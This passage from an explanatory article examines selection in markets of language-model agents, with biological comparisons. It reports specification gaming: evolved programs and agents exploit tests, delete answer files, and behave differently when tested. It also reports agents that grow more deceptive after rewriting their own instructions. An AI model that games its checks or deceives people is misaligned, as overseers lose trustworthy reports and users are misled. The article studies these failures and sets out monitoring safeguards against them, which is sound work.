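Qi and colleagues tested their method on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small and by now old language model, and limiting each agent to short outputs. Training raised the population's score from 15.9 per cent to a mean of 43.9 per cent, 8 points below the officially reported 51.9 per cent for a single agent without these limits. Their headline result of 57.0 per cent, which beats the single agent, comes from the best run.

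The best run may also have been unusually lucky. It was 13 points above the mean for the original settings. With three other settings for rent and rewards, the means were between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent, and the best runs were only 5 or 6 points above them. Someone who trains one population should expect a result closer to the mean. If they train several and pick the best, its score will tend to overstate how well it performs in general, an effect known as the winner's curse.

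Qi and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using a financial research test in which each agent could use only one tool. They call amending failed agents "exploration" and mutating rich ones "exploitation".

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
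| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The test had only 20 questions, so the 4.5 points that auctions added to the mean amount to less than one question. Removing exploration had a much clearer effect, halving the mean. Comparing only the best results can obscure such differences. Without exploitation, the best result was only one question below the full market's, but the mean fell by 19 points.

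### Selection or rewriting

Without exploration, the mean score was 26.0 per cent, far below the 45.0 per cent that the population scored before training in the run Qi and colleagues describe in detail. Selecting and mutating the richest agents was therefore not enough, and apparently did harm. Amending failed prompts may help because it corrects mistakes, which is a form of directed mutation. It may also preserve variety. If every agent with a particular tool goes bankrupt, amending one of them can bring the tool back, but copying the richest agent can't.

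Neither explanation shows how much selection contributed. Measuring that would require keeping the rewriting but choosing parents and which agents to remove at random, much as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their neutral condition. Qi and colleagues report no such run. Removing exploitation doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because it stops both the copying of successful agents and the rewriting of their prompts.

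On a test of scientific reasoning, descendants of a single agent accounted for nine of the 11 successful training tasks. Over five generations, the prompt in this lineage grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Selection probably determined which prompt was developed further, while the language model supplied the improvements. Qi and colleagues do not claim that any particular line of the prompt caused a success.

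In another test, agents wrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud computing centres. The cost fell from about $1,035 to $657 in the best run. Several prompts improved after specific failures. For example, an agent that had wasted resource-intensive evaluations was told to run lighter checks first. But each training task also continued from the program left by the previous one, so the program could have improved even if the agents had stayed the same. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary coding system that also builds on earlier programs, only reduced the cost to $930. Continuing from earlier work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the market from that of using specialised agents.

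Rewriting works best if it targets the agent that caused the failure. Bankruptcy doesn't always identify that agent, as the example of the innocent checker showed, and reading the record of a failed task may not help much. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that language models struggle to find the step that caused a failure because the records are full of irrelevant detail.

### How agents that add nothing can get rich

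The training procedure in Economy of Minds breaks Baum and Durdanovic's rule against new money, because it gives new agents starting wealth without taking it from their parents. Suppose a useless new checker starts with 20 units and pays 8 for each task. It can pay for two failed tasks but goes bankrupt on the third. The system cancels only the third task's payments, so the planner and the solver have each gained 6 units though every task failed. If useless checkers keep arriving, the agents that supply them can keep profiting, and the richest of these suppliers becomes a parent.

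An agent can also get paid for work it hasn't done. Holland describes "parasite" rules that send the signal another rule is waiting for without doing the work behind it. They usually lose money because the next rule also checks the environment, and if it can't act, it doesn't pay. A language-model agent may be easier to fool. Suppose the checker runs only when there is a note that the solution has been verified. An agent that bids 6 and writes the note without verifying anything receives 8 from the checker. It gains 2 units each time, at the solver's expense, for as long as the checker can keep paying.

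Groups of agents can support useless members too. Payments within a group cancel out, so its survival depends on whether it makes money from outsiders. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eliminates a colluding group if every subgroup that might survive would lose money. Otherwise the group may persist or even become a monopoly.

The bidding rule can also let a worse agent displace a better one. Suppose a checker with a 90 per cent success rate bids 8, and a newcomer with an 85 per cent success rate bids 8.1. The newcomer earns 8.5 on average, so it makes a profit. It outbids the better checker every time, leaving that checker with no earnings and rent to pay. Later newcomers may push the price up until only the best agents can afford it. Qi and colleagues prove that this happens in the long run, but their proof assumes that there is always a chance of nearly ideal agents appearing.

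### When useful agents go unpaid

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, studied the opposite failure. Their agents' language models stay fixed, but each agent learns how much to bid, so this market includes individual learning. In a simulated translation network with one agent for each pair of languages, many agents were the only possible buyers of the previous agent's work. These agents learned to bid almost nothing, so their suppliers could not cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the market collapsed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs helped. With two agents per language pair, two of the four bidding methods still did poorly, but with four agents per pair, all four methods worked.

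Economy of Minds could have the same problem even though its agents don't learn to bid. A newcomer with no rivals in its first auction gets a bid just above zero, so it pays the previous agent almost nothing, however useful that agent's work was. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping several agents for every step.

On questions that required searching several collections of documents, Gemp and colleagues' market answered 73.4 per cent correctly, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same model. With a different bidding method, the market answered only 40.0 per cent correctly. A central language model also rated how relevant each agent was to the question, so the choice of agents did not depend on the market alone.

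### Measuring a contribution directly

An operator can also estimate an agent's contribution by running the task again without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) defines an agent's credit as the team's score minus the team's score without that agent. If a team solves 70 per cent of tasks with its planner and 60 per cent without it, the planner's credit is 10 percentage points. An agent that only pretends to verify solutions would get little or no credit if the other agents could do about as well without its note.

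Under this method, removing the only agent that can submit an answer leaves nothing to score. If two agents do the same necessary work, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that removing an agent also changes what all later agents read, and that the result measures the value of the agent's presence, not of a particular message.

*Shapley values*, from game theory, solve the problem of duplicates by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which a team could be put together. The two duplicates would then share the credit equally. But an exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the team, which means eight scores for three agents and 1,024 for ten. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values to train teams of language-model agents, and describes precise credit assignment in such teams as still largely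 unresolved.

Removal tests take too much computation to run for every agent on every task, but an operator can use them to check a market. Before copying the richest agent, the operator can repeat a sample of tasks without it. If the scores don't fall, the agent may owe its wealth to its position in the chain.

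## Finding changes that selection was not meant to cause

Even when credit goes to the right agents, selection can change traits that nobody meant to change. Breeders call it a *correlated response* when an unselected trait changes because it varies with a selected one. An operator who watches only the score may miss such changes.

The market experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026 shows how large such a change can be. Each run worked as follows:

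1. Twenty agents start with 1,000 units of money each. All use the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts, which are variations on one short instruction to answer arithmetic questions.
2. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answers the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earns 100 units for any answer.
3. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brings a fine of 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents pay 1 unit for every token they write. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model produces.)
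4. Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt and leave the population.
5. Each replacement gets a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random.

Each market had ten runs, as did a neutral control without money. In the control, two randomly chosen agents left in every round, and the newcomers inherited rewritten prompts from randomly chosen parents. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rule.

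| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though right and wrong answers earned the same. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. An agent that writes 309 tokens, the initial average, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that writes 110 tokens loses only 10 units a round, so it outlasts the experiment and has many chances to become a parent.

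Late in the runs, prompts in the token market had come to include "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral control. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the token-market agents, which saved money by giving useless answers, to the selfish AI that some researchers expect competition to favour, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

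### What the neutral control adds

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, from 38 to 67 per cent. Chance alone would produce a change this large in about 4 per cent of such experiments. Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and correcting for that number raises the figure to about 12 per cent, so the rise is not statistically significant. But ten runs are too few to rule out a mutation bias towards longer, more careful prompts.

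Other evidence makes a bias plausible. Gurkan and colleagues found that language models repeatedly rewriting a program tend to return to a few structures, even without selection. But their experiment used small programs, so it doesn't show which way prompts would drift.

Comparing each market with the control instead of its starting level changes the estimate of what selection achieved. The accuracy market gained 57 percentage points from its starting level but ended only 27 points above the control. The token market lost 27 points from its starting level and ended 57 points below the control.

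The control matches the token market better, because both had about 48 newcomers per run. The accuracy market had only about 19, so mutation bias had fewer chances to act there, and selection probably contributed more than 27 points. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The fourth, a rise in token use in the accuracy market, did not differ significantly from the control.

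### The equation for correlated traits

Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral control alone, so selection did not create the link.

The breeder's equation covers one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, developed a method for several traits at once. With token use as trait 1 and accuracy as trait 2, the changes from one generation to the next are

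Δ*z̄*₁ = *G*₁₁β₁ + *G*₁₂β₂

Δ*z̄*₂ = *G*₁₂β₁ + *G*₂₂β₂

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *z̄*₁ and *z̄*₂ are the population's average token use and average accuracy.
- β₁ is the effect of token use on relative fitness among agents with the same accuracy, and β₂ is the effect of accuracy among agents with the same token use.
- *G*₁₁ and *G*₂₂ are the variances of the inherited parts of the two traits, and *G*₁₂ is their covariance.

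In the token market, agents with the same token use earn the same however accurate they are, so β₂ is zero. Average token use then changes by *G*₁₁β₁ and average accuracy by *G*₁₂β₁. Dividing one by the other gives

Δ*z̄*₂/Δ*z̄*₁ = *G*₁₂/*G*₁₁ = *r*σ₂/σ₁

where *r* is the correlation between the inherited parts and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If the relation is linear and offspring inherit both traits in full, *r* is simply the correlation among the agents. Lowering average token use by one standard deviation then lowers accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations.

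The effect is smaller when inheritance is incomplete. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2018) gives a formula that multiplies *r* by the square roots of the two heritabilities. Suppose *r* is 0.82, token use has a heritability of 0.64, and accuracy, which depends more on luck in a short test, has a heritability of 0.25. If the parents' token use is one standard deviation below average, accuracy falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.33 standard deviations. A correlation that comes only from luck doesn't carry over to offspring, for example when an agent happened to write more steps on one question.

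The equation also predicts that accuracy changes more per token in the accuracy market than in the token market. When selection acts only on token use, accuracy changes by *r* standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in token use. When selection acts only on accuracy, accuracy changes by 1/*r* standard deviations, which is about 1.5 times as much if *r* is 0.82. Compared with the neutral control, accuracy was 0.45 points higher per extra token in the accuracy market and 0.26 points lower per token saved in the token market. The ratio of about 1.8 is reasonably close to the prediction, given how uncertain the difference in token use was in the accuracy market.

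Protecting accuracy would reduce the saving in tokens. Suppose that selection against token use would lower it by one standard deviation in a generation if accuracy didn't count. To keep accuracy constant, an operator has to add a reward for accuracy 0.82 times as strong. This reward raises token use by 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67 standard deviations, which cancels two-thirds of the saving. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both traits.

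### When a trait's average hides selection

A trait can stay almost the same, or fall, while selection favours more of it. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes 94 bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan, of which 39 had survived a storm. The survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average. Yet among bugs with the same head, wing and other measurements, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive.

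The average thorax size fell slightly even though selection directly favoured large thoraxes. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, and the storm strongly favoured small wings. Direct selection on the thorax contributed +0.58 standard deviations to the change in its average, and selection on wings contributed −0.53. Smaller effects from the two other traits brought the total just below zero.

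An operator can separate these effects in the same way, using multiple regression to estimate how the number of successors depends on all the measured traits together. But the result can mislead if an important trait was not measured. If nobody had measured the wings, direct selection for a larger thorax would have seemed less than half as strong.

### High scores without the intended result

In the token market, the price correctly measured token use but left out accuracy. A score can also fail to measure what it is supposed to reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such failures from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

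In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across land. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over rather than walked, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

In another case, researchers ran GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a different experiment, one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

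These outcomes can occur without any intention to cheat. Mutation produces variants at random, regardless of the experimenter's goal, and those with high scores leave more offspring. As Lehman and colleagues point out, exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A variant that exploits one is therefore more likely to arise first, and its descendants can take over before a real solution appears.

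Evolution with language models has the same problem. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined programs that schedule database transactions. The best one scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Selection spread this trick, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, this evolutionary method's advantage over independently written programs fell to 2 per cent.

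*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an evolved program that was supposed to spread work evenly among a language model's specialised parts, called experts. It got a high score for balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also encourage unwanted behaviour without selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents bid for contracts. Each agent had a private profile with its true skills, costs and delivery time, but the client saw only the agents' statements. Another model compared these statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed what both sides had said and whether it had won, then rewrote its own instructions.

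Ying and colleagues tested six models on 50 contracts. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the average share of turns containing a false statement rose from 48 per cent before the rewriting to 63 per cent afterwards. The rewriting strengthened an existing tendency, since before it the agents made at least one false statement in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the model.

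The average win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent, but this is hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the two sides' win rates should add up to 100 per cent, but the rates reported before the rewriting add up to 12 per cent at most.

Telling agents to win honestly did not solve the problem. In a smaller test that also permitted deception, Gemini and Kimi received this advice before rewriting their instructions. They still made false statements in about 40 per cent of turns and more than five false claims per session. Agents without the advice made about 3.7 false claims per session, though these were spread over more turns.

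Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test this. Each agent changed its own instructions once, no agent left copies, and they never introduced a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones. The experiment shows how competition can change an individual agent, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues' agents stayed fixed and only the makeup of the population changed.

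Agents that rewrite themselves need information about results and permission to edit their instructions, so an operator can stop the rewriting by withholding either one. That would not have helped in the token market, where the agents already had neither. The operator would have had to change which agents left successors.

### Watching traits that the score leaves out

Operators can catch many unintended changes with the following procedure:

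1. List the traits that matter to users but don't affect the score, such as accuracy, completeness and honesty.
2. Measure these traits in every generation, both in the selected population and in a neutral control.
3. Set a minimum for each trait, and don't let agents below it become parents, however high their scores.
4. Read some of the evolved strategies and look at what the agents produce, starting with the highest scorers.
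5. Stop if a trait moves further from the control than a limit chosen in advance. Go back to the last acceptable generation and correct the score or the minimums before continuing.

A short neutral run before selection begins can help predict unintended changes. In Pilgrim and colleagues' control, accuracy and token use were already strongly correlated, so an operator could have predicted that penalizing only token use would lower accuracy.

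Comparing a population only with its own starting point can hide a problem. If accuracy in the token market had stayed at 37 per cent, it would have looked safe, but it would have been 30 points below the control. That gap would have suggested that selection was cancelling an improvement from mutation.

Agents must be tested on enough tasks for gradual changes to show. Accuracy in the token market fell by about 1 point per round on average. If 20 agents answer one question each, chance typically moves a measured accuracy of 37 per cent by about 11 points. With ten questions per agent, this falls to about 3 points, or somewhat more if related agents make the same mistakes.

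Some minimums are easy to check. Oved and colleagues recommend storing a single number for how much of the task each candidate completed. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving programs that choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. Two programs got misleading scores because the test didn't check whether they kept the permitted amount, and adding that check fixed the problem.

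When no simple number can be used to detect unintended changes, a second model can inspect each candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent reads the code of every program that passes the test. If the agent decides that a program exploits the test, that program can't become a parent.

Minimum scores on short tests are unreliable. If parents must answer at least six of ten questions correctly, an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent passes 38 per cent of the time. Combining results from close relatives with similar strategies gives a better estimate.

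Reading the strategies works well when they are prompts. The instructions to show no reasoning would have immediately explained the fall in accuracy. Code takes longer to understand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied 11 mathematicians using the evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve. They judged solutions mainly by looking at the mathematical objects the programs produced, which was much quicker than studying every program.

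Operators can also make loopholes harder for agents to find. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that language models exploited tests more often, and in subtler ways, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could make only limited edits. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents that modify their own code used such exploits more often when they could see the functions that checked their work.

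Correcting a score can open another loophole, so the procedure has to start again after every correction. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, the researcher Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some of the creatures that evolved were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the part that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times higher, and only watching them showed why. They had a heavy head on a long pole and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air without a jump.

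The procedure misses traits that nobody thought to list and failures too rare to appear in a test. If a strategy fails badly in one task out of 1,000, a test with 200 tasks has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such failure. Setting a minimum for one trait can also shift the damage to another. For example, agents that have to be accurate might save tokens by leaving out warnings.

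Agents can also evolve to behave differently when someone tests them. Charles Ofria, whose experiment appears in Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to prevent a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the program if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while but then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

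Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Some programs then evolved to speed up their copying randomly, only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could later copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the population itself and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Operators of language-model agents can similarly check samples of ordinary work as well as special test results.

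## Testing whether selection caused the improvement and whether it lasts

A population's average score can rise for at least five reasons other than selection, and an operator can test for each of them.

| Other explanation | Test | Evidence against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks became easier | Give the first and last generations the same tasks | The last generation still scores higher |
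| Mutation bias | Run a neutral control | The selected population ends well above the control |
| Drift | Repeat the whole run several times | Nearly every run improves |
| Agents learned during their lives | Clear their memories before testing | Scores hardly fall |
| The underlying language model improved | Run stored founders on the current model | The founders score no better than they did at first |

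If drift were equally likely to raise or lower the average, all five runs in a set of five would improve only 3 per cent of the time. But mutation bias can push every run upwards, so repeating the run doesn't replace the neutral control.

Suppose a population's score rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the language model behind the agents changes during the run. At the end, the operator clears all memories and tests three groups on the original tasks with the new model. The stored founders score 58 per cent, the last agents of a neutral control score 61, and the selected agents score 67. Of the 20-point rise, 8 points come from the new model, 3 from mutation bias, 6 from selection and 3 from what the agents had learned. This split is reliable only if the causes don't affect one another. For example, if the founders' prompts suit the new model badly, the test will understate the new model's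 contribution.

These tests require the operator to store everything that determines how an agent behaves, including its prompt, code, tools, settings and, if possible, the model itself.

### Frozen ancestors in Lenski's experiment

Biologists can revive real ancestors. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. This takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so each population goes through over 2,000 generations a year. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the populations reached 82,000 generations in Texas before returning to Michigan.

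Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80 °C. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe how they compare these samples:

1. Thaw an evolved sample and a reference strain, and grow them separately under the experiment's usual conditions so that both are used to them.
2. Mix equal volumes of the two. A harmless genetic marker makes one form red colonies and the other white.
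3. Count the colonies of each colour, let the mixture grow, and count again.
4. Divide the growth rate of the evolved bacteria by that of the reference strain.

For example, if the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold in a day and the reference strain 50-fold, the relative fitness is ln 150/ln 50 = 1.28.

Lenski and colleagues made over 1,100 such comparisons to test whether fitness was still rising after 40,000 generations. They tested nine populations, because the usual method no longer worked for the other three. All nine had higher average fitness at 50,000 generations than at 40,000, and higher still at 60,000. If each population's three measurements had fallen in random order, this would have happened about once in ten million experiments.

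The fitness gains between 40,000 and 60,000 generations ranged from 2.5 to 7.6 per cent and averaged 5.1 per cent. A curve fitted to earlier data, on which fitness keeps rising but ever more slowly, had predicted 3.9 per cent, while a curve with an upper limit had predicted only 1.3 per cent. On the first curve, fitness relative to the ancestor is about 1.26 after 2,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000, so much of the improvement came early.

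A population with higher relative fitness doesn't necessarily do better on its own. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produced fewer cells than their ancestor when each grew alone, partly because the evolved cells were larger. The same can happen with agents that compete for customers or resources, so an operator should test current agents and stored ancestors separately as well as against each other.

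### The same gain by different means

The 12 populations improved in similar ways on glucose but differed in other respects. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that after 2,000 generations, changes in fitness varied between populations about a hundred times as much on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, as on glucose. Mutations often affected the same genes in several populations, but usually at different places.

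The largest difference concerned citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks, the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were feeding on citrate. The first bacteria able to do this had appeared at around 31,000 generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other population has gained this ability in the two decades since.

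Blount used the frozen samples to test whether any population could have gained the ability to use citrate at any time. No citrate user arose from 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or from 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to produce one. Earlier mutations in that population had therefore made the change possible, or at least much easier.

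Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the first citrate mutation into stored bacteria from different times in the experiment. It raised fitness by a barely measurable amount, about 1 per cent, in the original ancestor and by 2.4 per cent in the bacteria in which it had arisen, but it was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations in between. Early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose brought much larger gains, so bacteria with the citrate mutation would have been outcompeted. The mutation had a better chance once improvement on glucose had slowed.

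An operator who repeated the experiment could confidently expect the populations to grow better on glucose, but not to start using citrate. Only one of the 12 populations did so, which is compatible with a true chance anywhere between about 0.2 and 38 per cent. A claim about how a population will achieve a result therefore needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that it will achieve it.

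### Antibody maturation

The immune system also improves by selection among short-lived individuals. After an infection or vaccination, B cells gather in clusters called germinal centres. Each B cell carries a receptor that can bind to a foreign molecule and that determines which antibody its descendants can produce. The process repeats the following steps:

1. B cells divide, and random mutations change their receptor genes.
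2. The cells compete to bind the foreign molecule and to get help from other immune cells, called T cells.
3. Cells that bind more strongly tend to get more help and leave more descendants. The others mostly die out within days.

No cell adjusts its receptor in response to how well it binds, yet the average binding strength rises over several weeks.

*Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* (DeWitt, Vora and colleagues, 2026) repeated this process in mice with B cells that all started with the same receptor. They examined 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres, 15 or 20 days after immunisation. In 117 of the 119, the typical cell bound more strongly than the original receptor. The average gain was about sevenfold after 15 days and tenfold after 20.

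Mutation alone would have made binding weaker. The researchers measured the effects of more than 4,000 possible changes to the receptor. About 36 per cent at least halved binding strength or the amount of receptor on the cell surface, and only 3.6 per cent at least doubled binding strength. They also measured how often each part of the receptor genes mutates, using disabled copies of the genes, on which selection could not act. When they simulated the same family trees with these mutation rates but without selection for binding, binding strength fell to about a third of its original level by day 15 and a fifth by day 20. Binding at day 20 was therefore about 50 times as strong as it would have been without selection, which is five times the gain measured from the starting point.

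DeWitt and colleagues also estimated the strength of selection. A lineage that bound ten times as strongly as its competitors roughly doubled in size relative to them every day. This advantage levelled off once binding was about 100 times as strong as at the start.

As in Lenski's experiment, the outcome varied less than the way it was reached. The descendants of one cell took over some germinal centres, while several lineages coexisted in others. How often a particular change appeared depended more on how easily it arose than on how much it improved binding. Of the useful changes, 64 required at least two mutations in the same small stretch of DNA, and only 1.8 per cent of cells had any of those 64.

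Family trees reconstructed from the surviving cells misleadingly suggested that binding improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Samples taken at different times instead pointed to a small early decline followed by a steady rise. The trees left out lineages that had died out, so the early ancestors looked better than the average cell of their time. Their most recent branches included harmful mutants that selection had not yet removed. An operator should therefore store a random sample of each generation as well as the ancestors of the winners.

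These figures come from a single starting receptor that already bound well. The researchers also calculated most binding strengths by adding up the effects of individual mutations. In antibodies they tested directly, this method overestimated the average improvement, giving about 11-fold instead of 8-fold.

### Reserving tasks that never affect reproduction

Selection can improve scores on the tasks used for selection without improving performance on other tasks. One reason is that strategies adapt to details of the selection tasks. Another is the winner's curse described earlier, which gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

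An operator can guard against both problems by dividing the tasks into three sets before the run:

- *Selection tasks* determine which agents reproduce.
- *Development tasks* help the operator decide when to stop and which run to keep.
- *Final tasks* measure the chosen agents once, after all other decisions.

Near-duplicate tasks should be in the same set, because otherwise an agent could do well on a final task by having adapted to a near-duplicate of it. A model that rewrites prompts must not have access to the final tasks. If the operator checks the final score after every run and reports only the best run, the final tasks have become selection tasks, and further claims require new final tasks.

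### Two searches for trading strategies

Luck is easy to mistake for skill in financial markets. In *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models evolved programs that traded Bitcoin in a simulation. In the four runs below, the programs' profits in 2024 determined which ones reproduced. The researchers reserved data from 1 January to 10 October 2025 for testing. Because this period was shorter, the last column compares profits per day.

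| What evolved | Profit in 2024 | Profit in 2025 | Change in daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original strategy) | $83,000 | $47,000 | −27% |
| How much Bitcoin to hold | $533,000 | $271,000 | −34% |
| How to place orders | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | −30% |
| Both of these | $973,000 | $473,000 | −37% |
| Both, and the data used to forecast prices | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | −50% |

The original strategy also earned less in 2025, so part of the decline probably came from the market. The evolved strategies' additional decline is a better sign of overfitting. It was small when only one part of the program evolved and largest when the whole program did. In that run, the 2025 profit was about 31 per cent lower than if it had declined only as much as the original strategy's.

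Kvasiuk and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the profits in that run. They imagined that every candidate was no better than the original strategy and that its profit varied at random, with a standard deviation of $17,200. The best of *K* such candidates should then earn at most about

$82,600 + $17,200 × √(2 ln *K*)

on average. With *K* = 335, this is about $141,000, far below the actual $1,855,000. Luck of this kind therefore can't explain the result.

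However, the evolved program traded about 15 times as much as the original, and larger trades increase both profits and chance fluctuations. To allow for this, Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the original strategy would have earned if it had traded as much as each evolved program. In 2025, the evolved programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount.

The *Sharpe ratio*, which divides average return by its standard deviation and scales the result to a year, also adjusts for differences in trade size. In 2025, it was 3.82 for the original strategy and 5.65 for the program in which everything had evolved. Over such a short period, chance typically moves a Sharpe ratio by about 1.1, so this difference is much less conclusive than the profits make it look. Comparing the two programs day by day would be more precise, because they faced the same market.

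Testing on reserved data also can't reveal errors in the simulation. The researchers assumed that an order went through in full whenever the price passed its limit. Their prices also combined several exchanges, so nobody could have traded directly at those prices. They caution that the results do not carry over to live trading.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, recorded every strategy tried in a search for ways to trade US stocks. A language model proposed 100 strategies without copying earlier ones, so the search selected one winner rather than evolving strategies over generations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used to choose it. Over 102 trials, including two reference strategies, luck alone could have produced a best ratio of about 1.21. On reserved data from the following four years, the winner's ratio fell to 0.18, while holding the stocks gave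 0.60.

Gencay also estimated the *probability of backtest overfitting*, which measures how often the apparent winner does worse than the median candidate on other data. The calculation divides the selection period into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, it finds the best strategy on those eight and checks its rank on the other eight. In the stock market search, the estimate was only 1 per cent, although the winner later failed. Most candidates lost money, so a poor strategy could still rank above the median, and a low estimate is therefore not enough to show that a strategy works. In a separate search of investment funds, the estimate was 80 per cent, and the winner did lose money on reserved data.

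None of these methods can detect leaked answers. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy access to the next day's returns, and it passed every statistical test, with a Sharpe ratio of 35 on the selection data and 52 on the reserved data. An operator has to prevent leaks by controlling what information agents can use.

### When conditions change

Even a real improvement may not last if the task changes. Suppose the best value of some trait rises by 1 unit per generation, and selection closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. The population falls further behind until the gap reaches 10 units, when selection raises the trait by 1 unit per generation and the gap stops growing. In general, the lag settles at the speed of change divided by the fraction of the gap that selection closes. If a population loses variety, that fraction shrinks and the lag grows.

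A population whose score has stopped rising on one task may still improve on another. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026), bacteria that evolved for 1,000 generations with too little nitrogen became 56 per cent fitter than their ancestors in those conditions. Bacteria that evolved under the carbon shortage used in Lenski's experiment showed no significant gain.

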